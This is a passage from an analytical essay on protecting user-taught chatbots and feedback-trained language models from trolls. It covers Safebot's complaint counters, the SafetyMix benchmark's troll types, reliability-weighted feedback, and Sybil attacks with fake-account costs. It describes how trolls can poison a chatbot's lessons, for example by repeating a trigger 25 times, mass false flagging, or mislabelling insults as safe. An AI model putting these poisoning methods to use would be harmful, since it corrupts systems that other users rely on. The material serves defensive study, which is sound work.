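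Users who don't object to a reply may still disapprove of it, and even their approval doesn't guarantee that it is inoffensive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and a closer look suggested that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. In Safebot, a user who likes an offensive reply adds a point to that reply's counter. A user whose objection Safebot fails to recognise, such as a sarcastic "Charming", presumably does too. A troll could also raise the counter deliberately by teaching Safebot an insult and then saying its trigger sentence 25 times. Safebot's published rules don't prevent this.

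Other rules limit the damage one person can do. Only the first response that a user marks as offensive goes into the malicious dataset. Safebot removes later ones from the main dataset but doesn't use them to judge new lessons, and it stops removing responses for that user after ten. Even so, 57 accounts could delete all 564 lessons from the first phase of the experiment if each lesson had been used only a few times. Most lessons probably had been used that rarely. The first four participants taught 22 responses that Safebot later used 314 times, or about 14 times each, but it used newer lessons much less. The counter therefore protects the most frequently used lessons, but a single complaint can delete many of the others.

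Safebot also penalises teachers. Someone who tries to teach it three different responses that it classifies as malicious can't teach it anything more. The next time it lacks an answer, it says so and suggests that they keep chatting. If a user's accepted lessons attract too many marks, Safebot removes all of that user's lessons. Chkroun and Azaria give two limits for this penalty. Their description of the investigation state sets it at three marks, as in the 2018 version, but their list of defences sets it at two marks from different users.

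The choice between a limit of two and a limit of three matters most for the busiest helpers, who have the most lessons that someone could flag. Suppose each lesson has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, always by a different person. A helper who has taught 100 lessons then has a 26% chance of losing everything with a limit of two, and an 8% chance with a limit of three. A limit of two also lets two trolls working together erase a helper's entire contribution.

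Chkroun and Azaria accept that a large deployment may need more than these rules. They suggest asking a crowd of people to judge the users whom Safebot flags as suspicious, and training a model on those judgements. This would bring back human reviewers, but they would check only the flagged users, not every lesson.

### Two experiments

The four people in the 2018 pilot used Safebot one after another. The first taught it 15 ordinary replies. The second, whose task was to make it as rude as possible, added 52, most of them offensive. One of the milder ones was "None of your business", in answer to "Where are you from?" The third person chatted normally and objected with phrases such as "Watch your language", and Safebot moved the replies she complained about to the malicious dataset. She enjoyed this and said she felt "like I have a mission". The fourth tried to teach two offensive responses,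 and Safebot refused one. The mechanism can therefore work with examples from a single objector, but two attempts are too few to estimate how often it does.

In the pilot, people taught the chatbot with sentences such as "If I say how old are you? say I am 24 years old". Chkroun and Azaria later dropped this format because users found it surprisingly hard. In the 2021 version, a user can teach a reply only when Safebot has no match or after an investigation. This also makes Safebot harder to attack, because a troll can't simply add a rude alternative to a good answer. The researchers intend to bring the old format back for experienced users to make Safebot less predictable, but this would also let trolls add rude alternatives once they had used Safebot long enough to count as experienced.

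The larger experiment used 192 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The instructions invited them to "take the role of a malicious or nasty user", but only 16 did. The first 93 people talked to a version called the "reckless-bot", which couldn't investigate complaints. The researchers then copied its 564 lessons into Safebot, so that both chatbots began the second phase with the same good and bad material. They randomly assigned 52 new people to Safebot and 47 to the reckless-bot.

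Safebot's users correctly marked nine responses as offensive and five as unrelated. Two teachers collected several marks each, and Safebot removed everything they had taught. Afterwards, participants said how far they agreed with six statements, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement about the chatbot | Safebot | Reckless-bot |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction was interesting | 5.40 | 4.79 |
| The interaction was enjoyable | 5.35 | 4.72 |
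| It is smart | 4.23 | 3.79 |
| It felt like a real human | 2.92 | 2.48 |
| It used meaningless responses | 3.75 | 3.85 |
| It used offensive or hateful language | 2.11 | 1.74 |

Only the differences in interest and enjoyment were statistically significant. They may have little to do with safety, because Safebot also let people replace irrelevant answers, and people may enjoy talking to a chatbot more when it reacts to their complaints.

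On the most relevant question, Safebot did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Chkroun and Azaria suggest that its users spent more time discussing any offensive reply, while people with the reckless-bot changed the subject. That is plausible, since an investigation draws attention to the insult. But both averages were close to 2 ("disagree"), so there wasn't much offence to reduce.

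The trend over time was more favourable. Later users of Safebot rated it less offensive than earlier users had, while later users of the reckless-bot rated it more offensive. This is the expected result of the method, because Safebot loses offensive lessons and the reckless-bot keeps gaining them. But each trend comes from only about 50 people, and one or two unpleasant conversations near the end could have reversed it.

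The experiment is better evidence that people are willing to correct a chatbot than that their corrections make it less offensive. Chkroun and Azaria don't report how many offensive replies went unchallenged, so we can't calculate what share users caught from the nine correct flags. The instructions encouraged people to teach insults but didn't encourage them to make false complaints, so the experiment did little to test the defences against false flags.

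### How reliable are users' flags?

Safebot's design rests on the assumption that an objection usually means something was wrong with the reply. Data from BlenderBot 3 allow a much larger test of this assumption. Paid workers in Xu and colleagues' study judged that 45.8% of the messages users had flagged as inappropriate were good, compared with 82.5% of messages with no feedback. A flag is therefore a useful warning but a poor reason for automatic deletion, because deleting every flagged reply would remove almost as many good replies as bad ones.

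Not all of those disputed flags were made in bad faith. The workers also approved of 53% of the messages that users had called nonsensical and 38% of those called off topic, and users have little reason to lie about either. Xu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the difficulty of judging conversation. The workers may also have been wrong in some cases, since a stranger reading an exchange can't know that a remark touched on a recent bereavement.

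Users also missed most of the inappropriate messages. They flagged about 0.1% of BlenderBot 3's messages as inappropriate, while the workers judged 1.1% of a sample inappropriate. Even if every flag had been right, users would have caught only about one inappropriate message in eleven, and since many flags were doubtful, the true figure is probably closer to one in twenty. Safebot's counter breaks even when users object at a rate of one in eleven, so with users like these a popular insult would tend to gain protection. Safebot's users may well object more often, because saying "Watch your language" is easier than pressing a button and choosing a reason. Some of BlenderBot 3's inappropriate messages also went to people who had provoked them and so had little reason to complain.

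Users' ratings can be unreliable individually but useful in large numbers. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 ratings from users, and it agreed with clear verdicts from paid workers 80.7% of the time. A model trained on fewer than a quarter as many judgements from paid workers reached 88.8%. Safebot, however, can act on a single complaint about a little-used reply instead of combining many ratings.

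Evidence from a question-and-answer website is more encouraging. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) compared how many abuse reports each user made with how many proved valid. The correlation was 0.80 for reports about questions and 0.92 for reports about answers, and the study concluded that users generally weren't misusing the system. These figures don't show what share of reports were valid, since the correlation would be perfect even if exactly half of every user's reports were wrong. But they do suggest that people who reported a lot weren't mainly making things up. The site also had community rules for users to apply, while someone deciding whether a chatbot was "inappropriate" has only their own taste to guide them.

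Even honest objections can reflect one user's taste. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* examined complaints and corrections from real conversations with AI models and used another model to judge whether each should apply to every user with the same question. The answer was yes for only 47.9% of them, and a human checker agreed with most of a sample of these verdicts. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should be vegan, but that doesn't mean everyone who asks for a pasta recipe should get a vegan one.

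The same study found that objections were very useful for repairing the current answer. A large model dealt with 70% of the problems when told only to improve its answer and 89% when also given the objection, although the automatic scoring of these repairs agreed only weakly with human checks. An objection is therefore better evidence of what one person wants than of what the chatbot should say to everyone. When a user confirms that a reply was offensive, Safebot removes it for everyone.

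### Voting before a message is sent

A system can ask several people to approve a message before sending it, instead of waiting for someone to take offence. Chorus, an assistant that Azaria also helped to develop, did this with paid workers, who proposed replies during the conversation and voted on one another's proposals. It sent a reply once 40% of the workers present supported it. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) describes Chorus's first month of public use, when 59 people held 320 conversations with it. On average, about two proposals per conversation failed to win enough support.

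The vote worked fairly well when there were enough voters. But when only one or two workers had arrived, Chorus skipped it to avoid keeping the user waiting, so a malicious worker could write whatever they liked. One user who asked how to back up a database got a link to a comedy video, followed by an insult. Huang and colleagues found only two such incidents, counting their own earlier tests. Some workers also voted for almost everything, which let through many poor messages.

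The voting system also could not protect workers from abusive users. One user sent them hate speech and threats, apparently believing that Chorus was a machine, and apologised on learning that people were reading the messages. The researchers themselves blocked the user when workers reported the abuse.

Chorus was also slow and expensive. Its first reply took 72 seconds on average, and the workers cost about $5 per conversation, or 28 cents for each message they sent. Voting would cost much less for a chatbot with taught responses, because it would need only one vote on each lesson, however often it repeated the reply. It could also hold a lesson back until enough people had voted, so it wouldn't have to skip the vote to save time. SimSimi does something similar by having ten users label a taught response. The voters still have to read the insults, but they don't receive them as answers to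 their own questions.

Holding lessons back might discourage helpers, since many people like to see their contributions appear at once. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, looked for this effect in 17 language editions of Wikipedia that had adopted FlaggedRevs. This system hides edits by newcomers and people without accounts from ordinary readers until a trusted editor approves them. Users with accounts become trusted automatically once they meet thresholds that each edition sets.

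Wikipedia's system was very effective at keeping poor edits out of sight. There was some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts, but Tran and colleagues found at most moderate effects on the amount and quality of contributions. This suggests that delaying what a chatbot learns from its users might not discourage them much, though Wikipedia's volunteers may care more about their articles than casual users care about teaching a chatbot.

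### Why Wikipedia can simply undo the damage

Most Wikipedia editions publish edits immediately and rely on people to undo the bad ones. Chkroun and Azaria compare Safebot to Wikipedia, and the two have much in common. Almost anyone can contribute to Wikipedia, many people watch over articles that interest them, and programs such as ClueBot NG, which uses machine learning, remove the most obvious vandalism.

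Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied periods when Wikipedia's ClueBot NG had stopped working. Bad edits took almost twice as long to undo, but people and other programs eventually undid them. An insult that Safebot's test misses can last much longer, because nobody sees it until someone happens to say a sentence that triggers it.

Wikipedia's volunteers also seem to disagree less about what to remove. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Baseline*, an analysis of edits from 2022, found that other experienced editors undid about 3% to 5% of the reversals that active editors made. Including challenges from newcomers and from the people whose edits were reversed raises the figure to between 8% and 10%. Both figures are far below the 46% of BlenderBot 3 flags that paid workers disputed, but the workers checked every flag, while a bad reversal on Wikipedia is counted only if somebody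 notices it and acts.

Wikipedia's biggest advantage over a chatbot is probably that people can notice a wrongful deletion. Everyone sees the same article, and its public history records who changed what, so a reader can find the deleted text and restore it. A chatbot's reply appears in a private conversation, and only the person who receives it can object. If a troll gets a harmless response removed from Safebot, the helper who taught it may never find out. Even a helper who notices can't restore it easily, because Safebot may reject the same lesson as a near match for something in its malicious dataset. A public record of removals, with a way to contest them, would make the chatbot more like Wikipedia, but it would also keep the chatbot's insults on display.

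Wikipedia also has administrators who can block persistent vandals. Bayer and Bri (2026), in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, summarise Ryan McGrady's study of more than 20 million entries in the English edition's block log from 2004 to 2024. Since 2020, most blocks have been automatic, preventive blocks of open proxies, servers that let people hide where they are connecting from. The other blocks have grown longer and the stated reasons vaguer, with "disruption" a typical example. McGrady interprets this as volunteers giving up some openness to save labour.

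Administrators can abuse this power as well. Bayer and Bri also mention research on the Croatian edition, where right-wing administrators distorted historical articles and used the site's neutrality rules to silence people who disagreed. Volunteers can therefore replace a paid curator, but some of them will need powers that other users don't have, and the community will need a way to remove those who misuse them.

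## Can a user's past behaviour show whether to learn from them?

Wikipedia's administrators block people who keep damaging articles. A program could do something similar for a chatbot if it can recognise trolls from several lessons, even when no single lesson is conclusive. Safebot's limits on repeat offenders are a simple version of this, but they depend on other users to object first. Ju and colleagues looked for a way to identify trolls from their lessons alone.

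### A crowd with known trolls

It is hard to measure how well a program detects trolls in a real crowd, because nobody knows for certain who the trolls are. Ju and colleagues therefore built SafetyMix, a benchmark with an artificial crowd. Each user supplies messages and labels them safe or unsafe, rather than teaching replies, and a safety classifier learns from the labels.

The messages came from a pool of 30,000 that paid workers had produced for an earlier study. Half were ordinary, and half were deliberately hard to classify, such as an insult without a swear word. About one in ten was unsafe. The researchers gave each simulated user about ten messages and made half of the users trolls by changing some of their labels. Each training set had only 200 messages because the task would otherwise have been too easy.

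| Type of user | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | Correct |
| Ordinary troll | Ordinary | Reversed 80% of the time |
| Master troll | Hard to classify | Reversed 80% of the time |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | Random 80% of the time |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Unsafe and hard to classify | Always "safe" |

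When half the users are ordinary trolls, about 40% of all labels are wrong. When half are lazy trolls, only about 20% are wrong, because a random label is right half the time. Lazy trolls may also be careless rather than malicious. Gaslight trolls are the most relevant to a chatbot that imitates its users, because people who chat with it don't label anything, so everything they write counts as acceptable unless something filters it out.

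### From disputed labels to suspect users

Most of the defences start with cross-validation. The program splits the training messages into several groups, sets one aside and trains a classifier on the rest. It then compares the classifier's predictions with the users' labels for the group it set aside, and repeats the process for each group. The program tests the classifier on messages it hasn't trained on because a classifier trained on a false label may have memorised it. A label is disputed if the prediction differs from it.

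The simplest defence handles each disputed label separately, either reversing it or removing the example. Another example-based method instead blends each label with the classifier's prediction during training, which reduces the effect of a false label.

A stricter defence discards everything from a user, including the labels that looked right, if more than a set share of that user's labels are disputed. The third approach removes the worst users entirely and then removes disputed examples from everyone else.

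The last method gives each message a score that depends partly on the message and partly on its author. Let *y* be 1 if the user marked message *x* as unsafe and 0 if the user marked it as safe, and let *p* be the classifier's estimate of the probability that it is unsafe. The trustworthiness of the label is

*f*(*x*) = *yp* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *p*),

which is just the probability that the classifier gives to the user's answer. The score is

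score(*x*) = α*f*(*x*) + (1 − α)*g*(other messages by the same user),

where *g* is the average of *f* over those other messages. The program drops any message whose score falls below a threshold.

Suppose a user marks "Only a mother could love that haircut" as safe, and the classifier puts the chance that it is unsafe at 60%. Then *f* is 0.4. With α at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.5, the program keeps the label if the user's other labels average 0.9, because the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.35 and the program drops it. Setting α to 1 ignores the user's record, while setting it to 0 ignores the message itself. (Ju and colleagues write at one point that α = 0 ignores the user, but this doesn't fit their formula.)

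### How well the defences worked

For each defence, Ju and colleagues trained a final classifier on the training data that remained after cleaning and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The error rates below, like balanced accuracy, give equal weight to safe and unsafe messages.

| Defence | Helpers only | Ordinary troll | Master troll | Safe troll | Unsafe troll | Lazy troll | Gaslight troll |
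|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Reverse disputed labels | 6% | 23% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| Remove disputed examples | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Blend labels with predictions | 4% | 24% | 28% | 16% | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| Remove users | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove users and examples | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
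| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, removing users gave a higher error rate (23%) than removing individual examples (19%). Combining the two lowered the rate to 12%, fairly close to the 8% that perfect knowledge would allow. Ju and colleagues' conclusion that user-based methods work best therefore holds only for those that also assess individual messages.

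This is probably because excluding a user discards their correct labels along with the wrong ones. An ordinary troll labels one message in five correctly. Wrongly excluding a helper removes about ten good examples at once, or a twentieth of the training set. When there were no trolls, some defences raised the error rate by as much as two points.

These figures are averages of ten runs, or five for the soft score and the blending method. Each mistake does more harm when the training set has only 200 messages, so a chatbot with millions of messages to learn from might be able to discard suspect users much more freely. But half the users in SafetyMix are trolls, which is probably a larger share than most public chatbots attract.

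### Why the defences backfired against gaslight trolls

The user-based methods had error rates of 28% to 38% against gaslight trolls, compared with 21% with no defence. Removing single examples also worked poorly. These methods do badly because the classifier that checks the labels has learned from the same users. Half of its training messages are subtle insults marked as safe, so it tends to predict that such insults are safe. Its predictions therefore mostly match the labels of any other gaslight troll it checks.

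A misled classifier may dispute more of the helpers' labels than the trolls'. If a tenth of the helpers' messages were unsafe, as in the original pool, the training set contained only about ten correctly labelled unsafe messages. The misled classifier is especially likely to dispute those labels, which the final classifier needs most. Averaging by user can make this worse, since a gaslight troll with ten labels the classifier agrees with has a better record than a helper who correctly marked a few insults.

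This can't be the whole explanation, because removing entire users discarded 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and none of the helpers', yet still produced the highest error rate. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was the absence of subtle insults with correct labels. That would make the trolls harder to detect, but the final classifier could still work well without such examples. When the trolls were perfectly identified, a classifier that learned only from the helpers' ordinary messages had an error rate of just 5%.

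### A test on real conversations

Ju and colleagues also tested whether the soft score could pick out bad responses among 527 messages that people had written in 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3. Three paid workers judged whether each message was a good response. These users hadn't labelled anything, so the researchers replaced *f* with a ready-made safety classifier's probability that a message was safe. For several values of α, considering the user's other messages as well gave better precision and recall than considering each message alone.

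The sample is small, and the classifier's target was slightly different from what the workers judged. In the source data, only 42% of poor human messages were rude or inappropriate, while the rest were off topic, nonsensical or bad in some other way. The user's record may have helped because people who are rude in one message often make little effort in the next, which is useful to know if the chatbot will imitate them.

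This was partly the gaslight problem again, because every message counted as safe by default. But the classifier had learned from data that researchers had collected and labelled earlier, so the trolls being examined couldn't corrupt it. The program could work without a curator for these messages because other people had already done some curation.

### Free ratings and paid judgements

Meta removed whole users from the data when it built BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on different sets of ratings. They measured how often each model agreed with paid workers about whether a message was good, using only messages on which all three workers agreed. They also tested whether each model could tell safe messages from unsafe ones.

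| Training data | Accuracy on good and bad messages | Accuracy on safe and unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| 94,428 ratings from users | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| The same ratings without suspect users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| 22,928 messages judged by paid workers | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Paid judgements and cleaned user ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Removing suspect users closed about a sixth of the gap between free and paid ratings. The remaining gap suggests that trolls weren't the main problem, or that this method missed most of them. Finding trolls also doesn't do much about honest mistakes and disagreements.

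The comparison is somewhat unfair to the users because the test measured agreement with paid workers, which would favour a model trained on such workers' judgements even if users' judgements were equally sensible. The paid workers also judged messages from both people and the chatbot, while users rated only the chatbot. The paid set was not as small as it looks, because typically three workers judged each message, giving nearly 69,000 judgements.

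The gap also shrank when Xu and colleagues used the reward models to train a small version of the chatbot. They scored its replies with their default reward model, which was trained on paid judgements, user ratings and existing safety datasets. The small chatbot scored 83.3% before this training, 89.5% after training with a reward model based only on users' ratings, and 90.4% with the default reward model. Since the default reward model also produced the scores, even that small difference may overstate its advantage. Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without a reward model gave only 85.1%. Using scattered ratings to build a general prediction of what people like therefore seems to help a good deal, even if some of the ratings are bad.

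For limiting offensive output, the safety figures are more important than the overall ones. Removing suspect users raised safety accuracy by only 0.3 points. When Xu and colleagues added the cleaned ratings to the paid judgements, overall accuracy rose slightly but safety accuracy fell by nearly three points. Safety accuracy rose to 98.2% when they combined the paid judgements with the uncleaned ratings and the existing safety datasets.

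One reason may be that people can sincerely reward the wrong thing. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting which replies would receive a heart sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users rarely like being refused. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* describes users who praise a model for giving in to an improper request, and such users might have an excellent record on every other subject.

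Paid workers judged less than half a percent of the messages in the data, yet their judgements produced a much better safety detector than four times as many rated messages from users, so a small amount of curation looks like very good value. The users' ratings may still be useful, because they cost almost nothing and come from conversations that paid workers might never have thought of starting.

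For Meta's full-sized BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues also threw out otherwise good examples of the chatbot's replies if the user in that conversation had written something unsafe. Much of what they discarded was probably fine, since workers had judged about 77% of the chatbot's replies in adversarial conversations to be good. With millions of messages, they could spare the data, but a chatbot with a few hundred lessons could not.

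### Learning how far to trust each rater

More recent methods estimate each rater's reliability while the main model is training. They have much in common with latent class analysis, which infers true labels and raters' habits from patterns of agreement. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the idea to raters who choose the better of two answers. Let η be a rater's reliability, meaning the share of their choices that are correct, and let *p* be the probability, according to the model in training, that the answer they chose really is better. The weight on that choice is

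*w* = *p*η / (*p*η + (1 − *p*)(1 − η)).

Suppose *p* is 0.4, so the model slightly favours the answer the rater rejected. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, the weight is 0.86 and the model learns mostly from the rater's choice. If the reliability is 0.55, the weight is 0.45 and training slightly favours the rejected answer. The program then moves the rater's reliability towards the average weight of their recent choices and repeats the process.

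Cao and colleagues tested this on choices from 227 human annotators. A Llama 3 model trained in the usual way beat a set of reference answers 39.3% of the time, compared with 44.4% for one trained with the reliability estimates. For a Mistral model, the figures were 26.4% and 28.8%. These are decent gains, but the test measured general quality rather than safety, and the annotators were not a group of trolls. The method also shares the weakness that gaslight trolls exploited. Cao and colleagues warn that if the model starts out badly misaligned, it may give high confidence to the wrong labels.

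*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* goes a step further.

That 2026 paper also gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters strongly agree than to controversial ones. This makes sense when disagreement comes from careless mistakes, but it could discount a few people who rightly object to something most raters miss.

A rater's consistency is another possible clue. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes asking people the same question again later, reworded or with the answers in a different order. The developer can then give less weight to raters whose answers keep changing. This should expose lazy trolls, who answer at random, but not safe trolls, who consistently mark everything as safe.

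It may also help to consider what a user can know. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when that user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. A user can easily check whether a recipe worked. Users also know whether a reply upset them, but nobody else can verify this, so a troll can lie about it without being caught.

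### Users without a record

All these methods need several lessons from each user. The imaginary users in SafetyMix supplied about ten, while SimSimi's real users taught about two pairs each. If a classifier disputes 20% of correct labels and 80% of wrong ones, it will dispute 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of an ordinary troll's. After ten labels, a rule that removes anyone with at least half of their labels disputed will remove 94% of the trolls and only 3% of the helpers. After two labels, it still removes 90% of the trolls, but it also removes 36% of the helpers. Requiring both labels to be disputed spares nearly all the helpers but misses more than half of the trolls.

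Trusting all newcomers would be risky. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's prompts and votes can lastingly change a feedback-trained model for everyone. A troll with a bad record can also become a newcomer again by opening another account.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) analysed this problem with a game in which strangers meet in pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the victim loses 1, and two cheats get nothing. If people can't change their names, they can keep cooperation going by all cheating anyone who cheated without good reason in the previous round. If new names are free, a cheat can escape this punishment by returning under a different one.

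The community could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one malicious person or one accidental error would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than making newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment until they have earned a good reputation. This is unfair to honest newcomers, but it is a consequence of letting people open accounts for free.

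An entry fee would let a community trust newcomers sooner, but it would keep out people who can't or won't pay. Friedman and Resnick preferred to have an outside body issue each person a single pseudonym per community. The pseudonym needn't reveal who the person is, but they can't replace it after misbehaving, so a chatbot with this system could permanently ban a troll while keeping its users anonymous.

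Birdwatch, a Twitter scheme in which users wrote notes to add context to misleading posts, combined several of these ideas. Twitter required a phone number from a trusted American carrier and at least six months on the site. New contributors could rate other people's notes straight away, but had to earn a score of five before writing their own. Contributors who repeatedly wrote unhelpful notes could temporarily lose that right. The scheme later became Community Notes. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes its announcement that the rule had raised the average quality of notes so much that it would now apply to existing contributors too. The announcement gives no figures, and some of the improvement may have come from discouraging casual contributors rather than trolls.

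A chatbot could adopt the same order by having newcomers label other people's lessons before they teach their own. Test items with known answers, like SimSimi's, could give each newcomer a short record within minutes. A patient troll would pass by answering these correctly, but would have to help label other people's lessons before teaching any.

### Trolls who behave well at first

A troll can also use a good record to get bad labels accepted. With α and the threshold both at 0.5, a user whose other labels average 0.9 can get any label accepted if its own *f* is at least 0.1, even if the classifier considers it 90% likely to be wrong. A higher α reduces this risk, but also gives less benefit of the doubt to a trustworthy user with an unusual opinion.

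Malicious users don't necessarily need much skill to disguise themselves. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that voting histories can expose careless malicious raters of chatbots, but not those who imitate ordinary voters.

In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) describe a system that limits the damage manipulative raters can do without identifying them. It predicts whether someone will like an item, such as a film, from other people's ratings. When that person later rates the item, the system works out whether each earlier rater made the prediction better or worse. Raters who improve predictions earn credit, and those who worsen them lose it.

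A rater's next rating can then do no more harm than the credit they have earned plus a small allowance. If the designers will tolerate 10 units of total damage from 1,000 fake accounts, each account gets an allowance of 0.01. A troll who has earned 0.5 units of credit can do up to 0.51 units of harm, which leaves the system at most 0.01 units worse off than if the troll had never joined. Honest raters gain influence as their record grows, so they have no reason to distort their ratings.

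A system that judges users by their past behaviour ignores some of what honest newcomers tell it. Resnick and Sami proved that this loss is unavoidable, because a well-informed newcomer at first looks much like a lucky guesser. They also proved that no useful system of this kind can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

The method would need some changes for a chatbot. Someone has to judge later who was right, and a troll might try to do this from other accounts. The method also lets good contributions offset bad ones, but fifty accurate labels don't make up for a death threat sent to a child. A developer could count severe offences separately and never let good contributions cancel them out.

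### Honest about some things and not others

One score per user may also be too simple. Someone might label insults fairly in general but mark every insult against a rival football team as safe. Their average would look good, but their bad labels would all fall on one subject.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* that ratings alone can't show which users to learn from when dishonest raters outnumber honest ones on a particular subject. Suppose one group says a joke is harmless and another says it is cruel. The ratings look the same whichever group is lying, so no way of averaging them can reveal the truth. The proof seems to contain a slip, because the supposed liars are telling the truth in one of the two cases it compares. But the basic point holds if nobody knows in advance which group is honest.

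One proposed solution is to check a random sample of cases against the truth and learn from these audits when to trust each rater. A simulation tested this with ten raters, of whom two were honest, three lied only in certain situations, and five approved of everything. The program learned to rely on the two honest raters and to adjust its trust in the three who sometimes lied to the situation. Auditing about 5% of cases was enough, but auditing fewer than 1% was not.

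Ghasemi and Crowley also show that trusting a liar does much more harm than distrusting an honest rater. The first mistake pulls the program's estimates away from the truth, and more ratings of the same kind won't correct them, while the second only slows its learning. This supports being cautious with newcomers, at least for a chatbot with plenty of users. If a small chatbot's few helpers are driven away, they may never come back.

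Auditing 5% of Cleverbot's 4 million daily interactions would take about 35 reviewers, compared with roughly 700 to read everything. But in the simulation all ten raters judged every case, so each audit tested all of them at once. If a chatbot's users supply ten lessons each and the developer audits 5% of lessons at random, about 60% of users will never have a lesson checked. The developer would do better to concentrate audits on users whose lessons reach the most people, and to have many users label each audited item so that one check tests them all.

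## What if most of the teachers act in bad faith?

If several users label each lesson, the developer can go with the majority instead of relying on a judge, as long as most of the labels come from helpers. Suppose a chatbot has 50 users and its developer sends each message to five of them, chosen at random, to label. If ten of the 50 are trolls who always give the wrong label, they will outvote the helpers on about 5% of messages. With 30 trolls, that rises to 69%.

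Trolls can spoil a vote without coordinating. Gao and Zhou (2013) proved in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that when most raters guess at random, majority voting is reliable only if the number of experts is much larger than the square root of the number of raters. Among 10,000 raters, 100 perfect experts would make the majority right about 84% of the time, while ten would make it only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

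Cross-validation has the same problem, because its classifier learns from the same crowd's labels. If trolls outnumbered helpers, its predictions would tend to match the trolls' labels and contradict the helpers'.

### One person, many accounts

A troll who can't find allies can open more accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) described this problem in peer-to-peer networks, which may store copies of a file on several computers in case one is faulty or hostile. In a Sybil attack, one computer poses as many, so it may end up with every copy.

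Without a central authority, participants can test newcomers with a task that uses up a scarce resource, such as a puzzle that keeps a computer busy. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with 50 times its power can pass as 50 participants. And unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, even a slow computer can pass it under any number of names, one after another. Participants can also vouch for newcomers, but an attacker with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for unlimited new ones. Douceur concluded that under realistic conditions only a central authority can prevent Sybil attacks. This authority would check people's identities, not what they teach, so it wouldn't be a curator, but the chatbot would still depend on it.

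Many sites rely on phone numbers for this. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that verifying a fake account by text message costs an average of $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. In the example above, adding 30 false accounts to a crowd of 20 helpers is enough to control 69% of the votes. Those accounts would cost about $3 to verify at British prices and $148 at Japanese ones. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one big provider's service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

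Limiting how often each account can vote makes an attack dearer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the cost. Leaving out the attacker's preparations, *N* false votes cost

(*N*/*m*, rounded up) × *a* + *N* × *c*,

where *m* is the number of votes each account may cast, *a* is the price of an account and *c* is the cost of casting one vote, such as paying a service to solve a CAPTCHA. Halving *m* doubles the number of accounts an attacker must buy. The paper suggests basing the limit on ordinary users' behaviour, for example on the median, but a limit at the median would also hold back half of the ordinary users. It also concedes that a rich enough attacker could hire real people to vote, which no such defence would detect.

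Fake accounts can quickly overwhelm a site. The news site Digg, which let users vote on stories, opened a public test of its new version on 14 January 2026 and shut it down on 14 March, according to TechSpot. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that automated accounts had undermined Digg's voting, though the company also blamed its failure to find a place among established rivals.

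Stricter account checks are spreading. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* describes a plan to make accounts that look automated verify themselves with a passkey or face recognition. This should stop a simple script, but it may not stop one person from confirming fifty accounts. In MIT's *3 Questions*, the researcher Tobin South discusses personhood credentials as a response to AI that can open accounts and pass as human. These credentials are digital proofs that an account holder is a real person. Limiting each person to one credential, as with Friedman and Resnick's single pseudonyms, would prevent Sybil attacks but not a raid by real people like the one against Tay.

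### Estimating each user's habits

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposes a method that can work even when most users are trolls. Several users label each message, and latent class analysis then infers which messages belong together and how each user tends to label them.

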